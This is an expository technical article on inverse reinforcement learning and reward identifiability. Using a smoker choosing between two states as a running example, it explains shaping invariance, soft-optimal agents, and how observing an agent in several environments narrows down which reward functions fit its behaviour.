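# Reward identifiability and planner-reward underdetermination in value inference

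## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Value inference means using the behaviour of a person or other agent to work out what they want. Economists do this when they estimate preferences from purchases, and computer scientists do it when they search records of human behaviour for a goal that a machine could pursue. It is difficult because people with different wants can act alike and a person can act against her own wants, so an observer may record every action correctly and still be wrong about the values behind them.

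A woman who buys a packet of cigarettes every day may also say that she wants to stop. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a 2022 household survey that 67.7% of US adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. To infer what this woman values, we need to know which wants explain her purchases and which purchases, if any, are mistakes by her own standards. She may enjoy smoking, or she may only get relief from withdrawal. If none of the purchases are mistakes, her statement that she wants to stop is weak evidence of what she values, but if most are, it is better evidence than the purchases. Her statement would still need interpreting, since VanFrank and colleagues caution that people answering such surveys may shade their replies towards what sounds respectable.

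### Environment, policy and reward

The formal treatment separates an agent's environment from what the agent wants. An environment consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It does not specify which states are good or bad. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses "environment" in much the same way, to mean a Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty) without the reward.

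A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns each pair of state and action a number that represents how much that step counts for the agent. The number need not stand for money or pleasure. A programmer can write down the reward for chess, as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody can write down the reward for the woman with the cigarettes.

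Most choices have consequences later as well as now, so the model also needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future weighs. The agent's total is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. A rational agent, in the sense used here, follows a policy that maximizes the expected total discounted reward from every state.

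Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward, finds a good policy for a known reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an observed policy, or from samples of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing IRL in 2000 and discuss it alongside dynamic discrete choice, an older branch of economics with the same aim. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models of the two fields coincide once their scales match. His examples include a health economist who wants to infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade off risk and benefit, and an engineer who wants to extract from expert pilots' flights a reward that will reproduce their flying.

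An observer who only wanted to copy the behaviour could stop at the policy, but the reward matters when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not measure the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how people with those preferences would respond to other rates. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Google researchers similarly inferred a preference function for routes from 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16–24%.

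### A two-state example

A two-state environment is enough to show how the problem arises. In state H the woman has the habit, and in state G she has given it up. Each day she chooses to "stay" in her current state or "switch" to the other, and either action succeeds with certainty. Here are four reward functions she might have, with the best action in each state when γ = 0.9.

| | Pleasure | Relief | Barrier | Wish |
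|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for switching from H to G | 0 | −1 | −20 | 1 |
| Reward for staying in G | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for switching from G to H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action in H | stay | stay | stay | switch |
| Best action in G | switch | switch | stay | stay |

Under "pleasure", every day that ends in H is worth 1. If she stays in H for good, her total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If she spends one day in G and then returns, her total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she stays. Under "relief", smoking is worth nothing and a day without it is worth −1. Staying in H gives a total of 0, and spending one day in G before returning gives −1. The gap is again 1, and a rational person with either reward function behaves the same way.

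"Barrier" describes someone who would be better off in G but finds leaving H too painful. If she switches, she loses 20 today and gains a stream of good days worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, a net loss of 11, so she too stays in H. "Wish" is the reward function that her words suggest. Under it, the best action is the opposite of what she does, so an observer can keep it only by assuming that she fails to act on what she wants.

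IRL in its basic form assumes that the agent is rational, so it cannot account for someone who acts against her own preferences. A common fix is to model the agent as making random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which uses the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit, explains why this is not enough. People also make systematic errors, because they hold lasting false beliefs or because immediate rewards lead them to abandon plans they made in advance. A method that allows only for random errors will mistake a lapse that recurs every morning for a preference. The mapping from what an agent wants to how she behaves, including any biases, is called the planner. An observer who does not know the agent's planner has to infer it as well as her reward function.

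### Identification and estimation

Now suppose the observer has perfect data. He knows the environment and the woman's exact policy, which is to stay in H and to switch back on any day she is in G. The identification problem is to determine which hypotheses remain. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes the idea from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949. Koopmans proposed reasoning as if the observer already knew the full probability distribution behind the data, which no finite number of observations can provide, to see what would still be in doubt.

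The hypotheses that survive make up the identified set. When the hypotheses are reward functions, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this set the "feasible set" and defines it relative to a stated model of how the agent chooses. Amin and Singh restate a theorem of Ng and Russell that, for a rational agent, the set consists of all the reward functions that satisfy certain linear inequalities, which the observer can compute from the environment and the policy. In the two-state example, let x be the reward for a day that ends in H and y the reward for a day that ends in G, and assume that nothing else matters to the woman. Her policy is optimal exactly when x ≥ y, so an observer who knows her policy perfectly learns only that x is at least as large as y.

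The set also depends on what the observer was willing to consider, even when the data are the same. If he assumes she is rational, "wish" is ruled out, since it has y = 1 and x = 0. If he allows that she may be systematically failing to do what she wants, "wish" stays in the set.

Estimation error, by contrast, shrinks with more observation. Suppose the woman is less regular than this and, when she is in H, stays with probability 0.9. An observer who has watched 100 such days will typically misjudge that probability by about 0.03, and one who has watched 10,000 will typically misjudge it by about 0.003. The additional days do not help the observer choose between "pleasure" and "relief". Kang's general argument is that if two reward functions produce the same policy in the same environment, any record of states and actions is equally probable under both, so no method that works from such records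 alone can tell them apart. He concludes that the failure comes from the model rather than from a particular estimator.

Counting unknowns leads to the same expectation. A random policy in the two-state environment consists of two numbers, the chances of switching in H and in G, while a reward function has four. Rawat and Rust make this point for the general case, where the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities may also be unknown.

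The two problems are easy to confuse in practice because a procedure can always return a single answer. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them separately. It first characterizes all the reward functions compatible with a policy, then selects one representative by a least-squares rule, and then studies how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward. The estimate can become arbitrarily precise, but it is an estimate of that representative, which the rule selected from the reward functions compatible with the woman's behaviour.

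Researchers often defend such a choice by appealing to simplicity. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and would rather scientists report the whole range that the evidence allows. His examples come from medicine and public policy, but his advice seems to apply at least as well to values. A doctor who treats "pleasure" as established because it is the simplest account of the purchases will see little reason to offer help with quitting, and the patient will be worse off if "wish" is the true reward function.

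### Two senses of "more data"

Collecting more samples of the same behaviour, such as another year of till receipts from the same shop, reduces estimation error but cannot shrink the identified set. That set is what remains even when the observer has unlimited receipts of this kind. As Manski puts it, gathering "more of the same kind of data" does not solve an identification problem.

More data can also mean a new kind of observation. Suppose that the woman has only ever been seen in H, where she stays. "Pleasure", "relief" and "barrier" would all fit any number of further days in H. Then an operation keeps her in hospital for a month without cigarettes, and she comes home in state G. Assuming she is rational, "barrier" is wrong if she goes back to smoking, and "pleasure" and "relief" are both wrong if she does not. Amin and Singh similarly distinguish between an observer who sees the full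 policy and one who sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the agent passes through. A trajectory doesn't show what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

An observer can also change the environment. A psychologist does this by rebuilding the maze and watching the same mouse again, and a government does it, without intending an experiment, when it doubles the price of a packet of cigarettes. The observer can also ask the woman questions. Her statements about stopping are a different kind of observation from her purchases, and they are the only reason anyone thought of "wish". But they narrow the set of possible explanations only when combined with some account of how a person's statements relate to what she wants.

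Such an account is an assumption, and stronger assumptions are the other remedy that Manski allows. Unlike new observations, an assumption may need support from outside the data, which matters a good deal when inferring values. If hypotheses that satisfy the assumption and hypotheses that violate it both fit the data perfectly, the data cannot confirm it.

### Wants under improved conditions

Everything so far concerns what the woman wants as she is. Some proposals for acting on people's behalf instead use what people would want under improved conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts, having thought the matter through, or being free of a craving they would rather not have. Someone must choose these conditions, which can be called idealization parameters, and the choice may change the answer. If the woman knew the exact risks of smoking, she might accept them and carry on. After six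 months without nicotine, she might find it hard to see the appeal. After a year of reflection, she might decide that she does not want to spend her life guarding against every risk, and start smoking again without guilt. Each of these conditions is an improvement in some respect, so finding out what she would want under better conditions requires choosing among them.

The choice of conditions, like behaviour, leaves several answers open, and it matters why. The difference between the answers may have no effect on anything she does, as with "pleasure" and "relief". It might be one that evidence can settle, as a month in hospital did for "pleasure" and "barrier". Or the answer might depend on which of her actions the observer is prepared to call mistakes, as with "pleasure" and "wish".

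## Reward ambiguity when the agent is known to be rational

Several reward functions can fit the woman's policy even if the observer is certain that she makes no mistakes. Which ones fit depends on whether her rewards attach only to states or to actions as well, and on whether she always takes the best action or only takes better actions more often.

### When a policy is optimal

The linear inequalities that define the identified set for a rational agent come from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh state them for rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the woman follows her policy, with a row for each state and a column for each possible next state. Let P_a be the same table when she takes action a everywhere. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

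(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

holds in every state, where R is the list of rewards and I is the identity matrix.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she keeps to her policy. If we call this total V, the condition becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV, meaning that no other action would take her, on average, to a better next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this in a few lines. A rational agent picks the action that maximizes R(s) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Since R(s) is the same for every action, only the expected V of the next state affects her choice.

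In the two-state example, with a reward of x in H and y in G, V(H) − V(G) equals x − y, which gave the condition x ≥ y.

The zero reward satisfies the condition for any policy in any environment, because V is then zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. An agent who cares about nothing has no reason to avoid any course of action, so every experimental result is consistent with the zero reward and further experiments cannot exclude it. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with strong preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would have to get some other agents wrong. They therefore require a method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

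When rewards can depend on actions, there are other degenerate solutions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention reward functions that give the agent a positive reward for whatever she does and zero for anything else. If that positive reward is the same in every state, such a function fits any policy that always picks the same action in the same state, without explaining the agent's choices.

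Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. Amin and Singh tested this rule with a range of penalties on 100 randomly generated mazes. Each maze had 100 squares, of which one had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. In every combination of maze and penalty, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5. The simulated agent behaved optimally and the observer saw its whole policy, so neither noise nor a shortage of data can explain the error.

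### Differences of units and differences of substance

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Representational ambiguity, the freedom to choose among equivalent reward functions, is harmless. Experimental ambiguity exists when the identified set contains reward functions that are not equivalent, so observing the agent in another environment could tell them apart.

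They prove that R is equivalent to αR + c for any positive number α and any constant c. Multiplying R by α multiplies the left side of Ng and Russell's condition by α, which cannot change its sign. Because the probabilities in each row of a transition table sum to 1, averaging a constant over next states returns the same constant. The constant's contribution to the left side therefore equals γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, that contribution must be zero. Adding c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the total discounted reward from every state, whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

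The same reasoning applies to rewards for actions, which is why "pleasure" and "relief" fitted the same behaviour in the two-state example. Every entry for "relief" is 1 less than the entry for "pleasure", which at γ = 0.9 lowers every total by 10, so her choices could not distinguish the two in any environment. This holds only if the 1 is subtracted in every state, including any state that represents the end of the process. If she could leave the process and receive nothing from then on, whether an ordinary day was worth 1 or 0 would affect whether staying was better than leaving.

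Amin and Singh remove the freedom in units by shifting and rescaling every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two reward functions are equivalent exactly when this procedure gives the same result for both. Amin and Singh also class the constant reward as representational ambiguity, because no experiment can exclude it. This classification seems awkward, since a woman who is indifferent to everything and a woman who badly wants to smoke differ in more than the units of their rewards.

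With only two states and rewards that depend only on the state, any solution with x > y normalises to 1 for H and 0 for G, so the only other hypothesis is indifference. A third state is enough to create experimental ambiguity. Suppose the woman can also use nicotine patches, that she can move between any two of the three states in a day, and that she always goes to H. The observer learns that smoking is worth at least as much to her as either alternative, but not whether patches are nearly as good as cigarettes or no better than nothing. He would need to know that to predict her behaviour if the shops ran out of cigarettes.

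Amin and Singh give the example of a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when this adds no steps. The same policy fits both explanations, but observing the agent in a maze with different walls can distinguish them.

### Potential shaping

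When rewards depend on transitions between states, a much larger family of reward functions leaves behaviour unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, which means giving a learning program extra rewards along the way to help it reach its goal sooner. Badly chosen extra rewards can distract the program from the goal. For example, if the woman received an extra reward of 1 each time she moved from H to G and no penalty for going back, she could keep gaining reward by quitting and relapsing forever.

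To prevent this, give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extras add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂), and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term goes to zero as T grows. The extras therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the total for every policy that starts in s₀, so whichever policy was best before is still best. If Φ(G) is 1 and Φ(H) is 0, the woman gains γ when she moves to G and loses 1 when she goes back a day later. Discounted to the day she moved, that loss is also γ, so the round trip earns her nothing.

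*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse, which is that without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the rewards other than positive rescaling and shaping of this form may alter the optimal policy. In a single known environment, some other changes also preserve the optimal policy. In the "barrier" example, the woman loses 20 when she leaves H. A loss of 30 would also keep her there, but no rescaling or shaping turns one reward function into the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterizing all the changes that preserve optimal policies in each task.

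The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so shaping leaves a rational agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor, as long as the extra reward is assigned to each transition. An observer may instead average the extra reward over the possible next states and include the result in r(s, a), the reward for the action. This average depends on the original transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust stress that if the observer uses it in an environment with different probabilities, the invariance fails and the original and shaped reward functions can lead to different behaviour. This is also why a second environment can help to tell them apart.

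### The soft-optimal agent

A strictly rational agent reveals which action is best but not by how much. Real people are less consistent, and most current work on IRL uses a model in which the inconsistency carries information. The agent in this model is called soft-optimal, a term that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also uses. She maximizes expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of her choice, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). The entropy is 0 if she always takes the same action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if she tosses a coin to choose between two actions.

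Write V(s) for the most she can expect in total from state s, bonuses included, and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for the value of taking action a now and behaving in the same way afterwards. Cao and colleagues derive her policy as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and V(s) equals λ times the logarithm of that sum. The temperature λ sets how random she is. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1. At λ = 1 she takes it about 73% of the time, at λ = 10 about 52% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 almost always. As λ approaches 0, she becomes the strictly rational agent of the earlier examples.

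Rawat and Rust object that it is not obvious why anyone would value randomness for its own sake. Economists instead derive the same formula by supposing that the woman always takes the best action, but that her reward each day includes something the observer cannot see, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep or an argument at work. If these unseen parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look random to the observer in exactly the way the formula describes. Kang proves that the two accounts are equivalent, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with full rationality, but the formula is still an assumption about how she chooses, and a person with systematic biases would not satisfy it.

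### One free number per state

Taking logarithms of the choice formula gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we write out Q and rearrange, we get

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy, λ, γ and the transition probabilities. If he also knew V, he could read off the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that he cannot learn V from the policy. Their first theorem states that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and for any choice of numbers v(s) whatever, the reward function

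r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes that policy soft-optimal and makes v the agent's true value function.

Cao and colleagues first substitute this reward into the formula for V, assuming that future states are worth v. The terms in γE[v(s′)] cancel, leaving v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the formula. To show that no other value function does, they consider the states where a rival would exceed v by the most and by the least. Because future values are discounted, any nonzero gap in those states would have to be smaller than itself, so the rival must equal v. Substituting v into the choice formula then gives the observed policy.

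Any two solutions differ by a term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], which is a shaping term with potential −v. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity left for a soft-optimal agent whose temperature λ is known. Her behavior reveals more than that of the strictly rational agent, who acted the same with a barrier of 20 as with a barrier of 30. It even fixes the units of reward, because doubling the rewards would make her choices more decisive. If the observer also has to infer λ, the units are no longer fixed, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged.

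Cao and colleagues use the general form of the earlier two-state count to show how large the ambiguity is. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because the last follows from the others, so it supplies n(k − 1) in all. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one for each state. On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, for example, a perfect record of behaviour fixes 400 numbers out of 500. One of the free numbers is the harmless constant, and the other n − 1 describe how much better it is to be in one state than in another. The observer sees how the agent ranks the actions within each state but never sees her choose directly between states, so he cannot tell whether she favours an action for its own reward or for the state it leads to.

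The result predates its statement in IRL. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that, in their models of dynamic choice, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential. Kang's June 2026 lecture note restates this as an "if and only if" theorem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended the identifiability results from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, which can include continuous quantities such as a dose of nicotine.

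### A worked example

Suppose the woman now tosses a coin every day to decide whether to stay or switch, so each has probability 0.5 in both H and G. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. If all her rewards are zero, the two actions are equally good in each state and a soft-optimal agent picks each half the time, so the zero reward fits her behavior.

Now take v(H) = 0 and v(G) = 1. Since log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, the theorem gives the following rewards:

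- staying in H: −0.69 + 0 − 0.5 × 0 = −0.69
- switching from H to G: −0.69 + 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.19
- staying in G: −0.69 + 1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.19
- switching from G to H: −0.69 + 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.31

Adding 0.69 to each reward does not change the agent's choices and gives the rounder numbers 0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. It also raises the value of both states by 1.39. The table compares these rewards with the zero reward and with a reward function that makes H the better state.

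| | All zero | G worth 1 more | H worth 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for switching from H to G | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for staying in G | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward for switching from G to H | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Value of being in H | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Value of being in G | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.39 |

In the middle column, leaving H gives her 0.5 less reward today than staying, but puts her tomorrow in a state worth 1 more. That gain is worth 0.5 today, so she is indifferent. In G, going back gives her 0.5 more reward than staying but lowers her future value by the same amount. The right-hand column reverses all the signs. The gap between the states could equally be 10 or 1,000, with rewards in proportion, and she would still toss her coin. A friend who could move her from H to G overnight couldn't tell from her behaviour whether the move would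 help her, harm her or make no difference.

### Picking one solution

An observer who needs a single reward function has to fix v. The easiest choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a | s). For a woman who stays in H with probability 0.9, this gives −0.11 for staying and −2.30 for switching when λ = 1. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly and generally differs from the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, so the observer learns no more than he would by copying her. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the agent considers only the present step.

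Economists more often choose one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume they know its reward. This gives one equation for the one free number in each state, and Magnac and Thesmar showed that the rest of the reward function then follows. Kang considers the assumption a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and predictions.

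For inferring values, Rawat and Rust's warning seems more important. Kang's example of an anchor comes from a study of when to replace bus engines, where the model includes the price of a new engine from the start. A day without cigarettes has no such price. If the observer of the coin-tossing woman assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both states, the only solution left is the zero reward, and he will conclude that she does not care whether she smokes. He would reach the same conclusion by assuming that her reward depends only on the state she is in, since only the zero column, up to a constant, gives the same reward for staying as for switching. Both assumptions give a unique answer, but both answers are wrong if the middle column is her true reward.

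A known deadline can remove the ambiguity without an anchor. Extending work by Kim and others, Cao and colleagues show that an observer can often recover the reward up to a constant from how the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches. The rewards must be the same every day, and the observer must know the end date and the value of the final state. In the two-state environment, two days are enough. If nothing of value follows the last day, only that day's reward counts. A woman with the middle column's rewards would then stay in H with probability 0.62, one with the right-hand column's rewards with probability 0.38, and an indifferent one with probability 0.5. But few decisions about smoking have a known last day, let alone a known value for what follows.

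## How observing the agent in several environments narrows the reward

Even a perfect record of the woman's coin-tossing doesn't show whether she would be better off in H or in G. More observations of the same coin-tossing wouldn't help, but observing her in other environments often does. Each environment has its own identified set, and if her reward function stays the same across environments, it must belong to all of these sets. The size of their overlap depends on which environments the observer can arrange and how much her choices reveal in each.

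### An experimenter with unlimited control

Amin and Singh begin with an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities for a strictly rational agent's environment. Rewards depend only on which of d states the agent is in, and the experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in every environment. They prove that the experimenter can recover all the rewards, up to scale and shift, in a number of experiments that grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the largest acceptable error after the rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

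The experimenter starts with a knockout tournament. She pairs up the d states and builds an environment where each state has one action that stays there and another that moves to its partner. An agent who stays in s when she could move to s′ reveals that R(s) ≥ R(s′). One environment can hold all d/2 pairs, so each experiment eliminates half the remaining candidates, and about log₂ d experiments find a state with the highest reward. A second tournament finds a state with the lowest.

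The experimenter then measures every other state against the best and worst states, which he changes so that an agent who enters one never leaves. In each remaining state s, one action stays in s and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On the rescaled rewards, the gamble is worth 1 − α a day, so the agent stays if R(s) is higher than that and gambles if it is lower. The experimenter adjusts α after each choice, halving the range in which R(s) can lie. He can do this for all the states at once, with a separate α for each.

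Offering the woman gambles would narrow down how much nicotine patches are worth to her, which her constant choice of smoking left open. Suppose that smoking has a reward of 1, patches 0.6 and neither 0. She prefers staying on patches to an even chance of smoking for good or having neither for good. She accepts the gamble when the chance of smoking is 0.75, accepts it again at 0.625, and refuses it at 0.5625. After these four experiments, the observer knows that patches are worth between 0.5625 and 0.625.

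With 100 states and an accepted error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 experiments, seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles. With 10,000 states it takes about 35. Amin and Singh consider this degree of control unrealistic. Someone would have to offer the woman a 25% chance of never smoking again and be able to enforce it. But the theorem shows that if an agent is not indifferent to everything, experiments can in principle remove experimental ambiguity completely, leaving only the choice of units.

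### Choosing from a limited menu

An experimenter may have only a fixed set of environments to choose from. A psychologist, for example, can move the walls of a maze but cannot let the mouse jump from one corner to another. The experimenter learns the most by trying every available environment, but if observations are hard to obtain, he has to decide which to try first. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. For each environment, the experimenter calculates the smallest volume of the identified set that the result could remove. He observes the agent in the environment where this volume is largest, discards the reward functions that the result contradicts, and repeats.

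The greedy rule plans only one experiment ahead, but it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy, because experiments have diminishing returns. A given result rules out a fixed set of reward functions, and the later it comes, the fewer of them are left to discard. Amin and Singh use this property, called submodularity, to prove that if the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

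They tested an approximate version, which compared ten sampled mazes in each round, on the same 100-square mazes, where observing a single maze had left errors of more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27. Picking mazes at random gave 0.97 at best, which the greedy rule reached after 16 mazes. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

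*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to soft-optimal agents observed only through sample trajectories. Its method cycles through the menu until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal the most about the parts still poorly known. On a menu of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycle needed 20 trajectories to match plain cycling with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wanders at random, which reveals that no reachable square is better than any other.

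How much it helps to choose environments carefully depends on which ones are available. In one test, Villin and colleagues used ten environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree. After 100 trajectories, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 if all the trajectories came from one environment, 0.032 if they came from all ten in turn, and 0.029 with active selection. Nearly all of the improvement came from using varied environments. Selection mattered more when some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were isolated. The loss was then 0.24 with one environment, 0.20 with all ten in turn, and 0.13 with active selection.

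### Why two environments can be enough

Each of Amin and Singh's experiments yields little more than one yes or no per state, but a soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities carry more information. Cao and colleagues show that with these probabilities, two environments are typically enough.

In one environment, the reward functions that fit the policy π are λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v can be any function of the state. Suppose the observer also sees the agent in another environment with the same states and actions but a different discount factor γ̃ or different transition probabilities. Write π̃ for her policy there, ṽ for her value function and Ẽ for averages over the new probabilities. If her reward function and temperature have not changed, then for every state and action

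λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)].

The observer knows everything here except v and ṽ. With n states and k actions, he has nk linear equations for 2n unknown numbers.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for all s and a

can hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that would not show in the first environment, and the right side is a change that would not show in the other. In a value-distinguishing pair, then, the only change that escapes notice in both is the addition of a constant.

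Their second theorem states that if the pair is value-distinguishing, at most one reward function explains both policies, up to a constant. Suppose two reward functions explain both policies. Each has its own v and ṽ that satisfy the long equation above. Subtracting one version of that equation from the other cancels the policy terms and leaves the equation in the definition, where w and w̃ are the differences between the two candidates for v and ṽ, respectively. Since the pair is value-distinguishing, w or w̃ must be constant. If w = c, the two reward functions differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = (1 − γ)c for every state and action. If w̃ = c, the same calculation in the other environment gives (1 − γ̃)c.

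### The two-state example completed

The coin-tossing woman had γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and her behaviour fitted the zero reward, but also a reward function that made G worth 1 more than H and another that made H worth 1 more than G. Suppose she is then placed in a "stuck environment", where neither action has any effect. When she is in H and throws her cigarettes away, a housemate leaves a new packet on the table. When she is in G and goes out to buy some, the shop is shut. She knows that her actions have no effect, and her rewards for attempting them are the same as before.

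Since her actions cannot change what happens next, only today's reward affects her choice. Under the zero reward, she still stays or switches with equal probability. If G is worth 1 more than H, staying in H is worth 0.5 more than switching, so she stays with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.62. In G, switching is worth 0.5 more than staying, so she stays with probability 0.38.

| Probability of "stay" | All zero | G worth 1 more | H worth 1 more |
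|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment, in H | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original environment, in G | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stuck environment, in H | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Stuck environment, in G | 50% | 38% | 62% |

The pair does more than separate these three candidates. Let Δ be v(G) − v(H) in the original environment. Because she tosses a coin there, her two actions in H must be equally good, so the reward for staying in H exceeds the reward for switching by γΔ, or Δ/2. The stuck environment reveals the same difference directly. If she stays in H with probability p, it equals log(p/(1 − p)). Therefore

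Δ = 2 log(p/(1 − p)).

A p of 0.5 gives Δ = 0, a p of 0.62 gives Δ ≈ 1, and a p of 0.993 gives Δ ≈ 10. Once the observer knows Δ, he can still raise v(H) and v(G) together, but this adds the same constant to all four rewards. He can now answer the friend who could move her from H to G overnight. Her choices in G give the same equation with the signs reversed, so he can use them to check the result.

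The stuck environment alone would not have been enough. Her choices there show how she compares the two actions within each state, but no action there moves her between the states, so her choices don't show how she compares H with G.

### Testing a pair, and predicting without identifying

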